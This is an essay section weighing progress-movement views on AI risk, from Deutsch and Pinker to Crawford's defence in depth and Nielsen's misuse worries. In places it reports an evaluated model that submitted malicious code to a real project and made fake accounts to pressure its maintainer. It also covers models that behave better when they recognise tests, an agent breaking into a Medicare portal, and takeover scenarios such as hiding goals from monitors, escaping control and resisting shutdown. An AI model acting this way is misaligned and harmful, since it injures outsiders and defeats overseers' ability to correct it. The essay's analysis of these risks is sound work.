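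In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), Deutsch argued that the laws of physics guarantee that machines could think, because the brain is a physical object and a computer can simulate any physical object. He thinks programmers lack an understanding of how people create explanations, and that bigger computers won't supply it. In his view, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with the full range of human mental abilities, would be a person. It would choose its own problems and criticise its own aims, including any that its makers had tried to install. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he wrote that trying to keep such a being obedient would be like slavery, and warned that slaves have good reason to rebel.

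Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky fear an optimiser, an AI that pursues a fixed goal with enormous ingenuity. Deutsch thinks this is close to a contradiction, because a mind creative enough to outwit humanity could also question its goal. He believes that moral questions have better and worse answers, which people discover by the same method of conjecture and criticism that produces other knowledge, so he expects moral knowledge to grow too.

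Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, AI could still be very dangerous. Universality concerns what a mind can eventually understand, and people can lose a conflict long before then. A person who thought a thousand times faster than everyone else would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and a digital person could also make thousands of copies of itself. The Aztecs were universal explainers as much as the Spaniards were, and the Spaniards still conquered them. Moral progress has also been slow. For centuries, some of the countries that led the world in science also traded in slaves.

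Deutsch also agrees with Popper that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. This argument means we can't predict what a discovery will be, but we may still be able to predict that discoveries will come. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make.

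### What the mathematical proofs test

Deutsch's followers often say that language models only recombine existing human writing. Recent mathematical results make that hard to believe, at least in any sense that would limit what the models can achieve. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

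Mathematicians had worked on both problems for generations, with most of the same literature these systems had. So either these systems can make valuable conjectures, or a machine can do some of the hardest intellectual work without the kind of creativity that Deutsch reserves for persons. The second possibility should worry his readers more, because it would mean that people can build an extremely capable system that never questions its goal.

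But mathematics suits AI unusually well. People had already stated the problem, and software can definitively check every attempted proof. Someone who proposes a new theory of ageing has to work out what would count as success, then wait for the results. The source of the main idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that the agents could have thought of the method themselves.

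### Pinker from 2018 to 2026

Pinker is less interested than Deutsch in what a true AGI would be. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he used dozens of charts to show that people had become richer, healthier, safer and better educated, then devoted a chapter to the catastrophes that might end this progress. He took nuclear war seriously but thought fears of AI were mostly fantasy. "Doomsday is hot," he wrote in an essay adapted from the book. The essay lists AI that turns people into raw materials alongside nanobots and teenagers who brew a deadly virus in their bedrooms.

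Freitas-Groff (2018) argued in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that the thesis and evidence of an earlier book by Pinker were compatible with a growing risk of rare disasters. The charts in *Enlightenment Now* are also compatible with that risk. A chart of war deaths drawn in September 1962 would have looked encouraging, but the Cuban missile crisis began the next month. Pinker therefore needs arguments about AI itself to dismiss the danger from it.

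Steven Pinker's doubts about superintelligence have changed little since 2018. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit, that it does not bring a desire for power, and that engineers would not hand control to a machine with absurd goals. He also argues that predictions of doom do harm. By 2023 he was describing discussions of AI and extinction as "unmoored" from psychology, evolutionary biology and the history of technology. Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and commented, "He is harsh, but my view is not far from his".

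In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity but still called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with Bostrom's imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as material. On 6 October Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker's arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed about debates but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable.

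### Is intelligence one thing?

In his letter, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that people can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can know only what somebody has learned about the world by observation and experiment.

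Alexander replied that his argument relies only on the everyday sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepts that improvement will eventually level off, but sees no good reason for it to do so just below human ability.

He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that language models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, three years before the Navier–Stokes proof, Pinker remarked that a model could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said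 of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

Alexander's last point is about whether "intelligence" refers to anything real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills.

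Alexander is right on most points in this exchange. Pinker's doubts about the pace of improvement were mistaken, and his idea of a mechanism suited to some problems didn't help him foresee how many problems such a mechanism would soon solve. But abilities that rise together don't necessarily rise without limit, and the proofs barely test Pinker's claim about experiments, because mathematicians can work without experiments. A system designing a new pathogen would have to wait for cells to grow, however fast it could think.

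That delay could give people time to notice what was happening. It can't show that AI will stop at human level, though, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is evidence against a natural ceiling at human ability, but it isn't evidence that progress in biology would be as quick, because Go needs no experiments.

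### Would it want power?

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says it doesn't supply the goal. The editor's introduction to Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes despots' urge to dominate others to natural selection in one species of primate, and sees no reason why engineers would build that urge into a machine.

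The distinction between intelligence and goals is a good argument against films about robots that hate people. The AI risk argument depends on the same distinction, since it means a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. In Premise 3, the system resists being switched off because staying on helps it achieve its goal, whatever that is, so the argument doesn't need to assume an alpha-male psychology.

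*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is Hollis Robbins' satirical scorecard of the exchange, written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. Robbins' Rand grants this for the sake of argument, then replies that a machine "wants nothing", since people built it to please. But a system that has learned to please whoever grades its work may do so by hiding its mistakes, which would cause trouble even if the system didn't want anything in the human sense.

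Pinker could instead make the narrower claim that most useful AI will do one limited task and then stop. That was a reasonable expectation in 2018, when the best-known systems played board games and labelled pictures, but it is less reasonable now that companies sell agents that work towards a goal for hours or days and choose many of the steps themselves.

### Would anyone build something so foolish?

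*Enlightenment Now* argues that the paperclip story rests on two absurd assumptions. The first is that people would be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it. The second is that the AI could rearrange matter at will but would misunderstand a simple instruction.

The second half of this overlooks the possibility that a system can understand exactly what people want and still do something else, because training must also make it act on that understanding. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure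 its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. So ignorance of right and wrong, or at least of what people consider right and wrong, does not explain what it did. This also counts against the hope that better moral understanding will bring better conduct, though Deutsch could answer that the model is not a person and doesn't understand anything.

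The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the AI risk argument. The model was working on a task people had given it, and nothing in the institute's findings suggests a secret plan or a wish for power. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. The model also did not put itself beyond correction, which is what Premise 3 is about.

Pinker might also point out that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, as one would expect if engineers test their products and fix what goes wrong. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect better values and partly a better ability to recognise a test. The replays alone can't show how much is due to each, and a model whose good behaviour depends on recognising the test would behave worse in real use.

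### Does talk of doom do harm?

Pinker's remaining argument would apply even if the risk were real. In 2018 he asked why people who believe humanity is finished would give up anything to save it. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that the world's future looked so grim that people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

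*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* objects that Pinker's phrase for such warnings, "the drumbeat of doom", is misleading. The survey is also weak support for his conclusion, because it doesn't show that warnings made anybody selfish. Gloomy people may just be more likely to agree with gloomy statements. Many of the people most frightened of AI have devoted their careers to making it safer rather than giving up. Clara Collier's example of nuclear power, which was overregulated partly because of public fear, supports Pinker's case better. It suggests that the greater danger from exaggerated warnings is bad policy rather than apathy.

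Korman (2026) makes a related complaint about the AI companies in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. After an OpenAI agent broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, Korman argued that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. Security teams do need to deal with such break-ins in ordinary ways, but an agent breaking into outsiders' computers is also a small-scale version of what people worried about loss of control have been predicting.

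### The November essay

Pinker's long answer to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on 23 November. It moves from the general idea of superintelligence to the stories people tell about it, beginning with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then covers the prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Pinker responds by asking "Really?", a question Alexander had said he would enjoy putting to Pinker after each sentence of Pinker's own writing.

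Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He also remarks that 2027, which had been the forecast's most likely year, was only six weeks away. The second remark is unfair, because 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing three years later.

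An abridged Chinese version of the essay, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), sets out a chain of six events that would have to happen for AI to exterminate humanity:

1. Somebody builds an AI with superhuman powers of invention.
2. It adopts the killing of every human as a goal, or as a step towards one.
3. It hides this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines.
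5. It overcomes armies, health services, rival AIs and everyone else who wants to live.
6. It carries out the whole plan without a fatal mistake.

Each event would need a probability of about 82 percent for the combined probability to reach 30 percent. If each had an even chance, the combined probability would be 1.6 percent.

The multiplication is correct, but the later events become much more likely if the earlier ones have happened. An AI that can invent weapons beyond human understanding and has fooled all of its makers would have a large advantage over a health service. If, for illustration, the first three events have a 60 percent chance each and the last three have 95 percent each, given what came before, the total is about 19 percent. Almost all of the disagreement is about the first three events, and listing six makes the story look less likely than it is.

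A catastrophe also doesn't need every item on Pinker's list. The same Chinese text retells a scenario from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which waste heat from an AI's factories boils the oceans, killing people who were never its target. An AI that took permanent control but left the submarine crews alive would also cause an existential catastrophe. The list is therefore a better argument against extinction in the strict sense than against losing control of the future. It is a good reply to anyone who finds a story more believable because it is detailed, since each added detail can only make the story less probable.

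According to Robbins, Pinker also calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points" and sees AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard. Alexander expects people to hand over control of these supplies. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to wait, because killing the people who run the power stations would shut it down too. The AI in the story waits for this reason and strikes only after it has its own factories and solar panels. The safeguard would last as long as people kept control of chip and electricity production, which would be hard if AI could run it more cheaply.

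According to Robbins, the two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants to ban it today.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their case on how AI spreads through an economy, which Pinker and Deutsch say little about. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in 2025. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades, and as a tool that people can continue to control.

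Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but tools and institutions have enormously increased human power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who use AI will gain power from it too, and that an AI can do serious damage only if somebody gives it access to things that matter. They would therefore put less effort into giving a model the right values and more into limiting what it can access, monitoring it and being able to shut it down.

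The July incident fits this advice well, since Claude Mythos 5 could attack an outside project only because it had internet access. It also exposes a weakness in the advice, because the institute's staff test dangerous models for a living and still left that access on. Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to give them more access every year, since an agent with no access is of little use.

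Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events, because so much depends on chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year or so earlier the gap had been 20 points. The prediction has held so far, but AI has caught up very quickly, and the next few contests will show whether chance limits people and AI to the same accuracy.

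In their argument about speed, they distinguish inventing a method from making products, and both from the much slower process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to move slowly, because their mistakes are expensive and regulators oversee them.

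So far the productivity figures support them. American output per hour was growing no faster than its long-run average even as AI was solving famous problems in mathematics. Cowen forecasts similarly slow adoption. The essay also suits other progress writers who want to take AI seriously without expecting either paradise or extinction. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

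But the AI risk argument requires only that a few companies use AI to build much better AI, not that the whole economy adopt it quickly, and those companies have adopted it very fast. A dangerous system could appear in a laboratory while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy an older one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a system would still have to get hold of money, machines and influence in a slow-moving world. That is a real obstacle, though in the July incident the AI faced only a small version of it, a software project and the volunteer who maintained it.

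The essay ends with policy. Some people want to stop the spread of powerful AI by limiting who may build or publish it, much as governments try to limit who has nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits will become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. They also think the limits would leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies, so one failure could do great damage. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. Examples include fixing software faster, protecting the people who maintain it, and requiring companies to report incidents.

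Most of these measures would be worth having no matter who is right about superintelligence. But a society can recover from a disaster only if it is still able to act, so resilience is enough on its own only for people who reject the premise that the first failure may be final (Premise 4).

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a follow-up, *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year, they and members of the *AI 2027* team published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*. The two sides agreed that present-day AI was still a normal technology and that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be one, but they still disagreed about how soon anyone would build it.

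## Safety as a part of progress

Narayanan and Kapoor want society to be able to withstand AI accidents, partly because they expect people to stay in control of AI. Jason Crawford also prefers many modest protections to one grand solution, but he takes the risks of AI more seriously than many of his allies do. He thinks making a technology safe is part of building it. He calls this attitude solutionism, which means accepting that progress creates problems and setting out to solve them.

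### Neither complacent nor defeated

Crawford applied the idea to AI in 2023 in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, a Roots of Progress essay for readers who love technology and feel tempted to fight every prediction of doom. He saw the subject splitting people into complacent optimists, who dismiss the dangers or play down the need for precautions, and defeatist pessimists, who dwell on the dangers, pass over the benefits and want progress to slow down or stop. A solutionist looks for dangers as hard as any pessimist, but does so to learn how to build the technology safely.

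Crawford argues from history that people have always faced fire, flood, famine and disease, and that technology made these less deadly but added boiler explosions, car crashes and radiation. He considers falling death rates as much an achievement of reason and science as rising incomes. For a long time, though, safety came second. Early cars had no seat belts, and X-ray technicians worked without shielding until many had to have their hands amputated. He is glad that companies now test new drugs and many other products before selling them. He thinks it rational for people to demand more safety from a new technology once the rest of their lives is so safe, an idea close to the wealth effect in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

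Crawford also shares the movement's complaints that safety rules have stunted nuclear power and delayed useful medicines, and that some businesses support them to keep out competitors. In 1820s Britain, before any passenger railway ran on steam, one writer hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford wants to reform this safety culture without abolishing it. He also argues that the public is already worried about AI, so if technologists don't offer a plan that lets development continue, governments will adopt somebody else's. He feared an agency that would approve almost nothing for decades, and preferred the way America was gradually letting driverless cars onto its roads.

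The claim that safety is part of progress doesn't settle how much safety to pursue. Crawford denies that there is any trade-off between safety and progress in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He was more careful in July 2023 on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*. He accepted that clinical trials make new drugs fewer and more expensive, but said the trials still count as progress because people want safe and effective drugs, as long as the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. The podcast version is better because it accounts for the need to work out how much speed a given precaution is worth.

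On this view, slowing down can be progress. Crawford told the podcast's host, Gus Docker, that genetic engineering had lost nothing overall when biologists paused some experiments for eight months, until they agreed on precautions at the 1975 Asilomar conference. He was also inclined to stop certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But he hadn't seen any broad technology, including AI, that he thought people should give up entirely.

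His model of a solutionist is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world was running out of natural fertiliser and faced famine. Crookes asked chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, rather than proposing to reduce the population. Within about twenty years chemists had done it, though not by the method he had in mind.

Docker asked what solutionism adds, since everybody already agrees that the alignment problem needs solving. Crawford answered that a philosophy can only frame a problem and engineers have to supply the details. Some readers of the 2023 essay had similar doubts. One pointed out that Crookes's happy ending depended on the chemistry, and that the world would have needed strict rationing and a huge research programme if fixing nitrogen had been much harder. Another reader distinguished optimistic solutionists, who expect almost any serious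 attempt at safety to work, from pessimistic ones, who think safe AI is possible but that the first ten ideas will fail for complicated reasons. A pessimistic solutionist might want to halt AI, or leave it to a single very cautious institution. So solutionists can completely disagree about whether to build advanced AI now, depending on how hard they think it is to make safe. Crawford's hopes rest mostly on how people made earlier technologies safe.

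### How cities stopped burning down

Crawford's main example is fire, the subject of *No silver bullet*, which he published on The Roots of Progress in January 2026. Great fires used to destroy large parts of cities. Boston had them in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872, and New York in 1776, 1835 and 1845. Crowded wooden houses caught fire easily, and people used open flames for cooking, heating and lighting. Today fires rarely spread across several blocks, and he argues that no single invention caused the change.

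Part of the improvement came from better firefighting. For centuries, people passed buckets by hand from the nearest river or lake. The fire hose, invented in the late 1600s, let firefighters aim water at the base of the flames, and steam pumps later delivered much more of it to higher floors. The pumps needed a lot of water, so cities installed hydrants and then had to upgrade water systems that couldn't supply enough in an emergency. Volunteer firefighters had been rowdy, and in at least one case they got into a fist fight with a rival team at the scene. Cities turned them into disciplined professionals.

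Faster warnings helped because fire grows exponentially. If a fire doubles in size every minute, a crew that arrives five minutes sooner faces a fire 1/32 the size. Watchmen shouting from towers gave way to the telegraph, the telephone and then the smoke detector. Automatic sprinklers went further because they detect a fire and start fighting it almost at once.

Electric light and heating seemed likely to make cities safer by replacing candles, lamps and stoves, but at first they made fires more common. Insurers suffered heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s investigators had traced the problem to faulty products and exposed wiring. One insurance executive recalled that petroleum had caused some of the worst fires until people understood its properties well enough to write rules for using it. He saw no reason they couldn't do the same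 for electricity.

The insurance companies sponsored a testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its staff bent and stretched wires, soaked them to see whether current leaked, and tested products against careless owners and "mischievous boys". One toaster, due to sell for ten cents, was in flames within six minutes. Staff also inspected factories and bought goods on the open market instead of relying on samples from manufacturers. Customers would pay noticeably more for products with the UL label, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923, thirty years after it began, UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year.

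Builders meanwhile removed much of the fuel by using brick, stone and concrete, and building codes set minimum wall thicknesses and required materials to pass tests. By the early 1900s, rich countries had mostly ended city-wide fires, but fires in single buildings still killed people. After the Iroquois Theatre fire in 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in 1911, codes came to require enough exits to empty the whole building, unlocked doors that open outwards, and fire-resistant furnishings.

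Crawford uses this history to argue against "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has a technological answer. He also thinks it corrects a common story that technology causes harm and activists and lawmakers then fix it. Cities needed laws and training to control fire, but they also needed a lot of engineering that few people remember.

### Many partial layers

He expects people to make AI safe in the same way, by adding one partial protection after another until together they are enough. Engineers call this defence in depth. On the podcast, Crawford compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but nothing can get through the stack if the holes are in different places.

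If each layer of protection stopped 80 percent of dangerous failures independently of the others, only 0.16 percent would get past four layers, and a fifth would cut that to about 0.03 percent. But if 2 percent of failures exploited a weakness common to every layer, as when an AI behaves well whenever it recognises a test, at least 2 percent would get through no matter how many layers people added.

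Layers work well against fire partly because a fire doesn't search for the gaps between them, as a capable AI with the wrong goals might. Crawford described a closer parallel on the podcast. Some early locomotive drivers held down the safety valve that kept the boiler from exploding, so the organisers of the Rainhill trials, an 1829 contest between locomotives, required at least one valve that the driver couldn't reach. People who design controls for AI also need to prevent tampering, but if Premise 3 is right, the AI itself will have a reason to tamper with the controls, and it may be cleverer than the people who designed them.

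Crawford has a partial answer to this. In *How to tame a complex system*, also from January 2026, he argued on The Roots of Progress that people can control things they can't predict. They don't know when the next flood will come, but they can learn how high a hundred-year flood is and build levees above that. They can't predict how germs will evolve, but sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have reduced deaths from infectious disease by orders of magnitude. He says people need to know how much a system varies. Germs are a better comparison for superintelligence than fire is, because they adapt to drugs. But germs don't plan, and people had seen many epidemics before they developed these defenses. Nobody yet knows the range of what a superintelligence might do, so Crawford's condition for controlling it isn't met.

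Fire insurers funded UL's tests because they paid for fire damage. Companies that use AI lose money when it makes expensive mistakes or exposes them to theft, so they and their insurers have a reason to fund tests for those problems. Insurers lack that reason to fund tests for extinction risk, because they would never have to pay claims for human extinction. Private testing is therefore likely to protect better against ordinary accidents than against the catastrophe that most concerns AI safety researchers, unless governments require or fund tests for it.

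Governments would also need to know what to test. Crawford's chapter on solutionism describes a 1938 American law that required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them, without specifying how. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration took about two decades to work out details such as how many animals to test, which species to use and how long to observe them. Leading AI companies now release new models every few months, so rules developed that slowly could be out of date before publication.

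### If the first failure is final

The biggest difficulty with the comparison is Premise 4, that the first failure may be final. Cities learned how to prevent fires from the fires they suffered. London had great fires in 1135 and 1212 but was still full of wooden houses when it burned again in 1666. Even after the rules improved, people kept finding gaps in them. In 1946 the deadliest hotel fire in American history struck the Winecoff in Atlanta, which its owners had advertised as "absolutely fireproof". Crawford wrote in 2023 that learning from disasters was a reliable path to safety, and that the only problem was that people had to die first. This method fails if the first disaster kills everyone.

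In "No silver bullet", Crawford complains that some people in AI safety reject any proposal that wouldn't hold up against the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that they have good reasons, since half-measures can create a false sense of security, weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster, and a disaster may be too catastrophic to learn from. But he finds this all-or-nothing thinking counterproductive and says people should "embrace every idea that can provide any increment of security".

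One reader of his 2023 essay wanted somebody to write software that would make it easy for developers to report how much computing power they had used to train a model, if they wanted to comply with a proposed limit. Another replied that they didn't see how this would prevent everyone from dying. The first reader admitted not knowing either, but said that nobody had a complete plan, and that pieces of one might buy time or combine with other pieces into something more useful.

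Crawford's reply is convincing against people who would reject a useful tool because it is incomplete, but less so against those who think all the tools together won't be enough by the time a dangerous system arrives. To answer them, he needs a reason to expect the tools to improve quickly enough.

On the Progress Forum, James Babcock had earlier asked Crawford about a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes human ability and keeps improving so fast that people have no time to respond (*All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*). Crawford couldn't prove that this wouldn't happen, but considered it extremely difficult to reason about and beyond people's ability to predict or control. He thought it more likely that, over years or decades, people would put AI in charge of financial markets, factories, power plants and vehicles, until an unfamiliar situation caused a crash that made the Great Depression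 "look like a picnic". That would be dreadful, but people could study it and rebuild, so it fits his method well. The only real reason he gave for thinking a hard takeoff less likely was that it is hard to reason about.

On the podcast, Docker suggested that AI might move too quickly for trial and error. Crawford replied that people had started worrying about AI safety extremely early, founding institutes before there was any capable system to study. He cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that a field needs either empirical data or a rigorous theory to make progress. AI safety had lacked both for decades. Crawford thought that earlier funding might have been wasted, but that the field's golden age might be beginning now that researchers had capable models to test.

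Most people who hold Premise 4 agree that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, but doubt that it will be enough. Researchers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to defeat them, and the lessons may not carry over to one that could defeat them. UL tested building columns in a furnace that got as hot as a real fire, but it is much harder to give an AI a realistic chance to seize power without taking a real risk. The AI may also recognise the test, as some models seemed to in the replays of the July 2026 incident.

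Space engineers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. They can't repair a probe by hand after launch, so NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect the ageing battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Being able to fix mistakes doesn't help if a mistake disables the means of fixing them. The lander had already worked on Mars for six years, which also suggests that people can sometimes succeed without a chance to start again. But NASA's engineers understood their lander far better than anyone understands how a large AI model works internally.

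### An obedient AI can still be dangerous

The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose article with Patrick Collison preceded the call for progress studies, has a different objection. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt that he should, and wondered whether science in general was a mistake. He considered taking his book about neural networks offline. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) came out of these doubts.

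Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of the world is always dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials, semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also helped to produce nuclear weapons. As knowledge grows, individuals and small groups gain more power to do both. Nielsen worries that somebody will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Such a recipe would be a version of the fatal ball in Bostrom's urn. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks that people will probably find one if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery.

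Making AI obedient wouldn't remove this danger, because an obedient AI would also help users who want to cause mass death. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives the example of a doomsday cult member who asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Members of one such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, tried to bring about the apocalypse in 1990s Japan. The historian Charles Townshend wrote that police found enough of their nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people.

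Developers can train an AI to refuse harmful requests, but Nielsen doesn't think this will prevent unrestricted systems from being built. He expects armies and some people who publish models openly to want systems without such restrictions. Restrictions are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen adds that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people will never fully agree on what an AI should refuse to do. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to remain easier to build than aligned ones.

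Nielsen also argues that much alignment research has made the world less safe. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and it later made ChatGPT much more polite and so more acceptable to the public. ChatGPT's success then helped set off a race to build superintelligence. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies fund it to make their products more attractive. The market does much less to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

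If Nielsen is right, Crawford's advice to embrace every increment of security is incomplete, because a measure can prevent small harms while bringing a larger one closer. Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. Crawford said on the podcast that safety depends largely on the technologists, who understand the systems best and make the daily decisions. But Nielsen worries that people at the major laboratories tend to adopt the beliefs that the market rewards.

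His criticism of alignment is probably too strong. Companies badly wanted chatbots that people would use, and might soon have found another way to make them polite, so the method may not have sped up the race much. An AI that nobody can control would also be dangerous in a world without doomsday cults. Nielsen accepts that control is useful, but compares it to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, who needs it but would lose races by training for nothing else. His more important claim, about misuse, holds even if critics are right to reject Premises 2 and 3.

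### What Crawford and Nielsen share

Despite this disagreement, both men think that science has greatly improved human life, that its dangers are real, and that safety takes deliberate work. Neither expects a complete solution. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that for progress "there is no cure", and that people could rely only on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Von Neumann's description would fit Crawford's account of fire. Crawford also trusts Esvelt's judgement on which virus experiments to stop.

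Their views of the AI risk argument overlap less. Nielsen assumes superintelligence for the sake of argument, and so accepts Premise 1 on the same basis. He finds loss of control plausible, but his case doesn't depend on it. Crawford expects AI agents to have somewhat different goals from the people they work for, as employees often do, so he accepts a mild form of Premise 2. He sees why an AI more intelligent than its makers would be difficult to control, but he isn't convinced that it would be impossible, and he can imagine AI remaining a tool.

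They differ most on Premise 4. Crawford suspects that danger rises as people adopt a technology and then falls as they learn to protect themselves. American road deaths, for example, peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and have declined since, even though people drive far more. He thinks humanity may now be near the peak of its overall vulnerability. Nielsen agrees that responding to problems as they appear has worked for thousands of inventions, and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But he fears that after that, new dangers will arrive faster than institutions can adapt. He gives examples of even experts being badly surprised. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) adds the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons,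 but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

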